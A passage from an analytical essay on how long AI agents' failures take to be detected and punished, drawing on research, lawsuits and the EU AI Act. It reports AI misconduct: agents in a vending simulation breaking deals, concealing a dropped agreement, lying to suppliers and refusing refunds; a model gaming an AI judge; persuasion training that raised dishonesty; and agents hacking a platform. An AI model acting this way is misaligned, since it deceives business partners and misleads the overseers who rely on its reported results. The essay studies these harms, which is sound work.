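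Wahi also describes a working system in which an AI judge graded another AI's explanations of the defects it found. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying words that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. There was no early gain to lose and no visible damage, but a manager who relied on the judge would have reported a large improvement.

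More pressure can also simply stop helping. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K is larger than log M, further optimization adds nothing and may do harm. Collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. To double a gain that is limited by data, a developer who has 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, though a large reward model again stood in for people. If it carries over to commercial agents, a defector's advantage from pushing harder on the same feedback will run out fairly early.

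### Pressure is not time

The horizontal axis of these curves measures optimization pressure, or how hard the system pushes toward its measured target, not time. In best-of-n sampling, going from 1,000 answers to 60,000 requires only more computing power and raises d from about 2.4 to about 3.2, so a deployer could pass the peak before its product goes on sale. But an agent that nobody retrains, and whose instructions never change, can stay at the same point on the curve for years.

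How quickly pressure builds depends on how often the deployer updates the agent. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the peak came after twelve equal rounds of retraining, a deployer that retrained every week would reach it in three months, and one that retrained monthly would take a year. An agent that revises its own instructions or memory after each negotiation could get there sooner.

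The harm may also take time to appear. A laundry can live off its savings for a while before it lays anyone off, and cheap towels last a few washes. Even then, someone has to measure what got worse. A hotel that checks its towels once a year may not notice a decline for months, however quickly the agent caused it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reached a similar conclusion theoretically. If people regularly update the agent's target to cover whatever they currently care about most, and the agent doesn't waste resources, each period can bring a real improvement. But the agent must change the world slowly enough for people to react, or it can do a lot of harm between checks.

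So the curve alone doesn't show that gains come early and failures late. The failure might come on the first day, after ten years, or never. To learn how long failures take, researchers have to watch agents at work.

### Faster code for two months

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can change many files, run tests and correct its own errors. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt Cursor and compared how the two groups changed over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out trends that affect both groups equally.

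In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as expected. After two months the advantage was gone. Over the whole period, which ran to August 2025, they added about 29 percent more lines on average. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30 percent and code complexity by 42 percent, and neither returned to its old level.

The pattern with Cursor resembles overoptimization, although Cursor is not strictly a maximizing agent. Developers immediately see how much code they are producing, but complexity hurts them only when they later try to change that code. He et al. found that more warnings and greater complexity later slowed projects down.

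The effect of complexity is too small to explain the whole loss of speed, though. The researchers estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300 percent to cancel the initial gain. They think many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. In months when developers were still adjusting Cursor's settings, their projects remained faster. Some of the apparent penalty for haste may therefore come from people giving up on the product.

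The findings also describe tools that are now more than a year old. Half the projects had three contributors or fewer, and a company with mandatory code review might catch problems that volunteers miss.

The code was public, and any of these open-source projects could have measured the added complexity in the first month by running the same checker. But code normally becomes more complex as a project grows, so a single team could not easily tell how much of the increase came from Cursor. That required comparing hundreds of projects, which He and colleagues did in a paper published eight to fifteen months after most of the adoptions. The added complexity was therefore hurting developers well before anyone had good evidence of its cause.

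### Small lies in large numbers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience, then checked whether the models had become less honest. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and posts about real news stories, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini played an audience of twenty characters, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou retrained each model on the winning messages, and in the version discussed below they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then flagged messages that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

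| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

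El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as 188.6 percent more disinformation from Qwen on social media. Most of the underlying rates are low, and some of the changes are tiny. If Llama wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, the 14 percent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about 27 flagged pitches instead of 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Dishonesty and success also did not always go together. Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's pitches became less accurate and sold hardly any better.

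Still, the low rates help explain how a failure can stay hidden. The trained model wrote in one pitch that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A buyer who feels cheated by that pitch cannot tell whether it was a rare slip or the result of a change in the seller's agent. An auditor would have to check about 36,000 pitches from each version of the model to detect a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. This assumes the usual statistical standards of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real change. For Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, about 500 posts from each version would be enough.

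A deployer that sends a million messages a week could collect either sample in a day, but a single customer will never see enough messages to do so. The deployer is therefore best placed to find such a problem early, but it also profits from the problem, at least while sales are rising.

### A year that ends before the reckoning

A model's headline score in Vending-Bench, the vending machine simulation, is its average over five runs of one simulated year each, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the run in which Claude Opus 5 set its record. Claude competed for customers on a busy San Francisco street with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and the three could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

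TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. After dropping a deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 kept quiet about it for a week while both rivals undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

As in the earlier runs, it is uncertain how much the misconduct contributed to the profit. In a year-end note quoted by Claude World, the older Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that refusing refunds had saved "hundreds of dollars over the year". That model made about $8,000, so refusing refunds explains only a small part of its success. Lying to suppliers may have been worth more. Opus 4.6 got a 40 percent discount by promising one supplier that it would order more than 500 units a month and buy from no one else. It was already buying from others, and it ordered from that supplier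 only once more.

Vending-Bench stops after a year, so its score leaves out any later penalty. In a longer game, the supplier would remember the agent's misconduct. If a similar test had followed Summit for its first year, it would have ended three months before the suppliers met at the trade fair. The high score shows that misconduct can accompany high earnings within twelve months, in a world without courts or regulators. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* adds that the models knew they were in a simulation, and they might act differently with real customers.

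Testers found the failures quickly. According to TechFeed, Anthropic's release material of July 25 reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among the company's recent models, and Andon Labs published contrary results five days later. Both findings may be accurate, since the two companies ran different tests. However, Andon Labs could read all the messages in its simulation, while a real supplier sees only its own correspondence.

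### Counting only what came to light

Nobody seems to have measured the detection lag across a large set of real AI failures. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database draw mainly on news reports. These reports are dated, but the day the harm began is often unknown, and failures that nobody has noticed don't appear at all.

Even perfect records would make detection look faster than it is, because agents have not been in wide use for long. Suppose 100 agents all started to misbehave eighteen months ago. Each has the same chance of discovery in any month, with an average wait of three years. By now people would have discovered about 39 of them, after an average of about eight months, and the other 61 would still be running undetected. A researcher who studied only the 39 known cases would put the average detection lag at eight months instead of thirty-six.

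The same bias affects the argument that bad agents fail quickly, because the examples that come to mind are the failures that somebody caught. This is not evidence that many hidden failures exist, but a list of quick discoveries cannot rule them out.

### Who is harmed, and who can read the log

Failures come to light fastest when they hurt the agent's users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days, after users complained. Cursor's users also felt the effects and could stop using it. The suppliers that Summit's agent lies to, by contrast, have no say in whether a hotel renews its contract. A harmed competitor loses sales every day, so it may have a stronger motive to investigate than a customer does, but it needs a reason to suspect more than ordinary competition.

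How long the failures stay hidden also depends on whether the victims can trace the harm to one agent. A supplier that loses a third of its margin may blame inflation, a new rival or its own sales staff. If several buyers use similar agents, the supplier may mistake their hard bargaining for normal market conditions. Tracing gets easier when victims can share what they were told, because a claim that sounds plausible in one email looks suspicious when ten suppliers have received it.

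An AI agent's misconduct could be easier to discover than a human's because its emails, and often its working notes, are stored automatically, whereas a salesperson can lie over the phone and leave no trace. These records help only if someone with a reason to look has access to them. Outside researchers could study Cursor's effects because open-source projects make their history public, but Summit keeps its agent's messages on its own servers. A company that expects trouble may also avoid creating evidence, as DuPont did when it taught its staff what not to write down.

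From month 56 of the story, purchasing agents must keep a record of every quote they cite. If the rule had applied earlier, a supplier with the right to inspect that record could have exposed the first false quote in month 3.

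## How long does it take a court to make a deployer pay or stop?

In the invented story, Summit's suppliers compare notes in month 15, sue in month 18 and collect their money in month 45. Once victims know who harmed them, a lawyer can draft a complaint in weeks. Getting money or a lasting order usually takes much longer, and how long depends partly on the defendant.

### From suspicion to payment

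Before suing, a victim has to trace the loss to somebody. A laundry that has lost part of its margin must be ready to show that Summit's agent lied to it, that it cut its price because of the lie, and how much it lost as a result. A lawyer who works for a share of the award will want to see most of this before taking the case. The right to sue also expires, typically after a few years, though for fraud that period often starts only when the victim discovers the fraud or should have discovered it.

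After a plaintiff sues, the defendant normally asks the judge to dismiss the case. If that fails, both sides enter discovery, in which each can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. A deployer of AI agents would have to hand over its message logs at this stage. Either side can then ask the judge to decide some or all of the case without a trial, and whatever remains goes to trial. The loser can appeal, which often adds a year or more. A defendant that posts a bond can usually hold off paying until the appeal is over. Interest accrues in the meantime, but in federal court the rate follows the yield on US government debt, which is a cheap rate for a fast-growing company to borrow at.

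U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026) has the latest official figures for federal trial courts, covering the year to June 30, 2026. The median civil case ended 6.9 months after filing. That figure includes every kind of ending, including settlements and dismissals, so a plaintiff who needs a judgment should expect to wait longer. For cases that went to trial, the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months.

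Very few civil cases reach trial. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* (2025) covers 355,243 cases that closed in the year to September 30, 2025. Only 1,462 of them ended during trial, after a median of 30.7 months. The Northern District of Florida inflated the total with 148,428 cases, as it was closing a large batch of claims over military earplugs made by 3M. Even without that district, only about one case in 140 ended during trial.

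The wait also depends on the court. In the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, the median time to trial was 29.9 months in the year to June 2026, down from 48.9 two years earlier. In Washington, D.C., it was 66.4 months. *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them* (Tata, 2026) ranks the Southern District of Florida as the fastest in 2025, at 16.4 months. These medians are based on few trials, so they vary a lot from year to year.

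Summit's twenty-seven months from suit to payment would therefore be slow for an ordinary case and fast for one that went to trial. But tried cases are not a random sample. The two sides tend to settle when they agree on who would win, and they go to trial when they disagree or when one has a reason to wait, as a defendant does if it earns money every month until the judgment.

Four recent cases against technology companies took very different amounts of time.

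| Case | Conduct | Suit filed | Main result | Months from suit to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon v. Perplexity | AI agent shopping on Amazon, 2025 onward | November 2025 | Injunction in March 2026, vacated in August 2026 | 4, then 9 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Downloads of pirated books, 2021–22 | August 2024 | $1.5 billion settlement, September 2025 | 13 |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Fatal crash, April 2019 | 2021 | $243 million verdict, August 2025 | About 51 |
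| US v. Google (search) | Contracts that made Google the default search engine | October 2020 | Order on contracts and data, September 2025 | 58 |

### An injunction that never took effect

A plaintiff who cannot wait for a trial can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the conduct in the meantime. The judge has to predict who will win and consider whether, without the order, the plaintiff would suffer harm that money could not repair.

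Amazon sought a court order against Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon first tried to block the assistant technically and sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop. It then sued on November 4, 2025, its first legal action against an AI company over a shopping agent, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

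On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's assistant from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She delayed the order for seven days, and the appeals court suspended it before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On August 4 the appeals court vacated the order. On September 10 it refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

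The decision depended on what "access" means in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to click. Only the browser on the user's machine exchanges data with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, helped by a tool, is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. They added that ruling for Amazon could have exposed ordinary shoppers to criminal liability. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

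WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns against reading too much into the ruling. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left other claims open, including tort claims. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. The case went back to Judge Chesney, who had set a trial date of September 27, 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*). That date is almost twenty-three months after the complaint, well under the national median.

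Perplexity grew quickly during the dispute. Airefs' *Perplexity Statistics June 2026* (2026), drawing on Reuters, puts the company's annualized revenue at $200 million in September 2025 and more than $750 million in August 2026. That month Nvidia was discussing an investment that would value Perplexity at more than $30 billion, over 50 percent above its previous valuation, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation*.

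Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* credits the jump in revenue to Perplexity Computer, a different product that launched in early 2026, so that growth shouldn't be treated as the proceeds of shopping on Amazon. The case isn't clearly an example of a late penalty either. The appeals judges thought Amazon would probably lose on the claims it had brought, so there may have been nothing to penalize. The case is better evidence that interim orders can come within months, but that the first judge's prediction of who will win is easier to overturn when new technology raises new legal questions.

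Summit's suppliers would have a more familiar claim, because courts have dealt with lies in bargaining for centuries. But they too would struggle to get an interim order, in their case because they have lost money, which a court can award later.

### A settlement bigger than the company once was

Bartz v. Anthropic is a rare case with both a clear date for the conduct and a large payment at the end, though it concerned how an AI developer got its data rather than what an agent did.

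Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. Three authors sued in August 2024. Their original complaint centered on Books3, a well-known collection of roughly 200,000 books, and discovery later revealed the much larger downloads. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In July he let the authors represent other copyright holders, with a trial due in December.

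This meant Anthropic could owe from about $360 million to more than $70 billion. The law allows between $750 and $150,000 per work for willful infringement, and the final list included about 482,000 works. Anthropic settled within weeks for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work.

When Anthropic began downloading, it was a new company with no product. It raised $124 million in its first big funding round in May 2021, and a $1.5 billion judgment that year would have destroyed it. By September 2025 it was taking in revenue at a rate of more than $5 billion a year, and investors had just put in $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The $1.5 billion it agreed to pay in the settlement was less than 1 percent of that valuation and under four months of revenue.

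The penalty was large, though, compared with the cost of acting lawfully. DuPont's case suggests comparing a penalty with the cost of the cheapest adequate precaution, which here was buying the books. At $25 a copy, which is a guess and excludes scanning, the works on the list would have cost about $12 million. Seven million copies would have cost $175 million, about a ninth of the settlement. If Anthropic's managers had foreseen a penalty of this size and thought the chance of paying it was above one in nine, buying every book would have looked cheaper, before discounting the penalty for delay.

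But Anthropic did not have $175 million in mid-2021, and buying and scanning millions of books takes time. Alsup's ruling quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic probably gained more from starting earlier than from saving money on books, and no court can take back that earlier start. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models, which is unsurprising because Alsup had found the training itself lawful. How much the early library contributed to Anthropic's later success is unknown.

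The money also arrives in stages. Under the settlement, $300 million was due almost immediately after the judge's preliminary approval in September 2025, and the last $450 million, plus interest, is due within two years of that approval. The final deadline falls more than six years after the first downloads.

### Six years from crash to verdict

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S was driving through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when the driver dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The harm and the car's manufacturer were both obvious immediately.

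The plaintiffs sued in 2021 but still did not get a verdict until August 2025. The trial began about fifty months after they sued, roughly three times the median for that federal district, which Tata ranks as the fastest in the country. Part of the difficulty was proving what the software had done. *The Washington Post* reported that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, and that a hacker hired by the plaintiffs then recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data on purpose.

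The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Becker's rule sets the penalty at the harm divided by p, the chance that the deployer has to pay, and punitive damages can raise the payment to that level. The total of $243 million is nearly six times Tesla's share of the harm, enough to make up for a chance of about one in six that such a case ends in payment. The jury may not have had this calculation in mind.

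Tesla's yearly revenue grew from about $25 billion in 2019 to about $98 billion in 2024, so the whole award was less than one day's revenue at the 2024 rate. Most of that growth came from electric cars that people would have bought anyway. The relevant gain is what Tesla earned by marketing Autopilot as it did and by letting drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and nobody has measured that.

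Tesla could have ended the case before trial by accepting an offer to settle for $60 million. On the figures alone, refusing made sense only if Tesla saw less than a one-in-four chance of losing $243 million. It may also have feared that settling would set a price for other victims' claims. Tesla announced after the verdict that it would appeal, and the trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the award in February 2026, nearly seven years after the crash.

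### A remedy for a market that had moved

The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over publicly known contracts that paid Apple, Samsung and others to make Google the default search engine on their devices. The case reached trial in September 2023, which is quick by the current standard of the Washington court that heard it. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He then held a second trial on the remedy, which he announced in September 2025.

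ChatGPT came out in November 2022, two years after the complaint and ten months before the first trial. By the second trial, people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time. Mehta wrote that he had been asked to "gaze into a crystal ball", whereas judges normally decide disputes about the past.

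The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement, partly because Google faced new competition from AI companies. He banned exclusive contracts and required Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He also extended the ban to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which did not exist when the government sued.

The delay may have spared Google a harsher remedy, because chatbots had weakened the case for strong action by the time the court was ready to act. The market may also have begun to correct itself, in which case a breakup designed for the conditions of 2020 would have done damage for little benefit. Competition from chatbots may help people who search the web today, but it doesn't help the search companies that never got a fair chance at default placement, and Google is now using its search profits to compete in AI.

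The judgment took none of those profits away. In this civil monopoly case, the government sought changes in conduct rather than a fine. Google's revenue from search advertising rose from about $104 billion in 2020 to $198 billion in 2024, though it would have earned much of that without the contracts. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

A late order against a deployer of AI agents could run into the same difficulty much sooner. If a court took four years to forbid Summit's agent from citing false quotes, agents by then might negotiate directly with suppliers' agents in a quite different way.

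### Companies can be sued for restraint too

On September 18, 2026, plaintiffs filed an antitrust suit over a proposed slowdown in AI development, six days after the essay proposing it was published. According to Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026), four AI companies had publicly agreed to slow their own technology for safety, and the plaintiffs call this an illegal pact to shortchange paying customers.

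American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. An agreement to hold back better products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures.

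This is awkward for a norm of limited ambition, which works only if competitors can trust one another to follow it. Harbor can lawfully decide on its own that its agent will stop at a good enough price, but if it agrees with Summit to do this, a hotel could argue that the two companies conspired to save it less money. The legal risk shrinks when a legislature imposes the limit, because each company is then obeying the law.

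The plaintiffs could sue the AI companies within a week because the companies had announced their position publicly, while Summit's suppliers needed a year to discover they had been deceived. Once filed, both suits go through the same stages, so filing early does not mean a penalty will come soon, and the AI companies may well win their case. The early consequences of their restraint are legal fees, the prospect of discovery, and perhaps some nervousness about talking to one another.

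### Does the threat work before the judgment?

These dates may overstate how long lawsuits take to deter deployers. A company that expects to lose a lawsuit in five years can change its behavior today, and its insurers and investors can push it to do so.

The official statistics give this some support. The great majority of cases end without a trial, and those closed without action by a judge took a median of 5.1 months. But the figures do not include who paid, how much, or whether the defendant changed anything.

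Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which changed how it obtained books well before any judgment because of the threat of liability. According to Alsup's ruling, the company had become "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", and in early 2024 it hired a former Google executive to obtain books in other ways. It made the hire about six months before the authors sued it, though writers and publishers had already sued other AI companies. It then bought and scanned millions of printed copies. But the change came almost three years after the first downloads, and Anthropic kept the pirated files.

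The other defendants responded less. Google paid $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021, the year after the government sued, and kept its contracts going through both trials. Perplexity fought Amazon and has won for now. Tesla refused to settle with Angulo and Benavides's family, but in the weeks after the verdict it settled two other suits over 2019 crashes on confidential terms. One late judgment can thus lead to earlier payments in similar cases, so the first defendant in a new field gets a longer delay than later ones.

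Expected liability also gives companies a reason to change only what creates the liability. WSGR Data Advisor concludes from the Perplexity ruling that companies should avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents visit. A company can do this without making its agent any more honest or careful.

Investors seem to take lawsuits into account. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, rose about 9 percent the day after Mehta's remedy decision, which suggests that shareholders had expected something worse. Their worry had lowered the share price for some time but had not led Google to drop the contracts. Anthropic's $13 billion funding round became public a week after the company told the court it had reached a settlement. Investors may prefer a known bill, even a very large one, to an unknown one.

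Insurers lose money when a client is careless, but they have few past claims involving AI agents to draw on, so it is hard for them to reward careful deployers with lower premiums. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from their policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion at that point. A deployer without cover has to bear its own losses, so it has good reason to be cautious if it has plenty to lose. A start-up with few assets would have much less reason, and its victims would have no insurer to collect from.

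## How long does it take to make and apply a new rule?

Summit's suppliers could sue because lying to get a better price was already illegal. When no existing law covers a company's conduct, or when a law covers it but nobody can detect the conduct, lawmakers may have to write a new rule first. In the invented story, that took thirty-six months. The European Union will take more than twice as long to put its main duties on high-risk AI systems into effect, and the US Congress has not yet passed a comparable law.

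### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. A legislature that looked at Summit in month 2 would have found satisfied hotels and no complaints. By month 20 it would have known about the false quotes, but many hotels might have closed their own purchasing departments by then.

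Products change all the time, while legislatures return to a subject only every few years, so a rule may fit an older product by the time it applies. This is called the "pacing problem", a phrase that the law professor Gary Marchant and colleagues popularized in a 2011 book about the gap between new technologies and their legal oversight.

A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but could make Collingridge's dilemma worse, because it would act on less knowledge. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct later.

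### The EU AI Act from 2021 to 2028

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI before its effects are fully known. It bans a few practices and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety features in medical devices. The table shows the Act's stages alongside what AI agents could do at the time.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | AI agents at the time |
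|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | GPT-3 can continue a text but cannot browse or shop on its own |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on its main content | Experimental agents built on GPT-4 use tools but often get stuck in loops |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Coding agents fix some real software bugs, though most attempts fail |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | OpenAI's Operator, ten days old, can click through websites to order groceries |
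| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models apply | Perplexity's Comet can shop for its users |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply, and the Commission can fine model developers | Claude Opus 5 has run a simulated business for a year and broken eleven agreements |
| December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) | Unknown |
| August 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems inside regulated products apply (originally August 2027) | Unknown |

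The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. Drafting and negotiation took about thirty-nine months, or about half of that time. The rest is time for companies to prepare, with twenty-four months set by the Act and sixteen added by a later amendment.

The amendment is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its preamble attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up supervisory authorities. The Act states many duties in general terms, so companies need standards to know which tests would satisfy them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline in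 April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. If the others are still missing in late 2027, companies will have the same argument for another postponement.

Postponing the duties was much quicker than creating them. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), lawmakers split the amendment off from a larger package and fast-tracked it to meet that deadline.

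Other parts of the Act moved faster. The first bans applied six months after the Act entered into force. The amendment also bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and that ban applied from December 2, 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. A company can obey a ban on a specific practice without waiting for a standards committee to define adequate risk management.

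The rules on general-purpose models, which include the language models behind most AI agents, also came fairly quickly, partly because a bill was already going through the legislature. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, and its duties began to apply in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out.

None of the high-risk duties would apply to Summit. The list of stand-alone high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education, policing and access to essential services, but not negotiating the price of towels. If Summit operated in Europe, its agent would generally have to let suppliers know that they were dealing with an AI, but they could not tell from this whether a rival's quote was real.

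### Three bills and an accord

Three major bills on frontier AI (the most capable models) were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

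Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after eighteen months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028, later than the EU's last high-risk duties. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The bill would also let a federal AI center limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and a regulator with that power could tighten the limits later without a new law from Congress.

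Congress can draft AI bills quickly, but passing them is harder. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a broad draft on June 4, and its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as the original FRONTIER Act on July 23. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* praised those seven weeks as fast for Congress on any subject. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but on September 17 Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

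Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of worries about AI and data centers, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). That improves the bills' chances, but the president can veto them. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on September 29, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them.

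The accord is much faster than any of the bills. On December 3 the administration and the companies set deadlines for four of its main goals. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, about three months after the accord. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January.

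The process is this fast partly because no company has to comply. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as "nonbinding". A company that misses a deadline may be embarrassed but owes no fine under the accord, and any company can decline to sign. The companies also hire their own auditors. Listed companies hire their own accountants too, but securities law requires them to, and a regulator inspects the accountants' work.

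Two weeks before the accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other organizations warned Senate leaders in a letter that earlier voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory standards and independent audits. In July 2023, seven AI companies had made safety commitments to the White House that were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. More than three years later, Congress had passed no such regulation. Temporary commitments can therefore last for years, though these may not have caused the delay.

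Voluntary terms can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception, and a court deciding whether a company was negligent may consider what its competitors normally do. If five companies audit their models and a sixth doesn't, the sixth may have to justify that choice in court after an accident.

The EU has tried a mix of the two approaches. Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, to show that they meet the Act's binding duties. Meta refused to sign the code, but the duties still apply to it. This arrangement is faster than waiting for standards and makes it harder for companies to escape the rules by not signing, though it relies heavily on companies' reports about themselves. An open letter summarized by Uuk asks the EU to build the capacity to check those reports. In November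 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. In one well-known case, rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### How a company can lengthen the wait

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call a company a "regulatory entrepreneur" if changing the law is a significant part of its business plan. Such a company starts work in a legal gray area, or breaks the law, and tries to become so popular that politicians are afraid to stop it. Their examples include Uber and Airbnb, which turned their customers into a political force.

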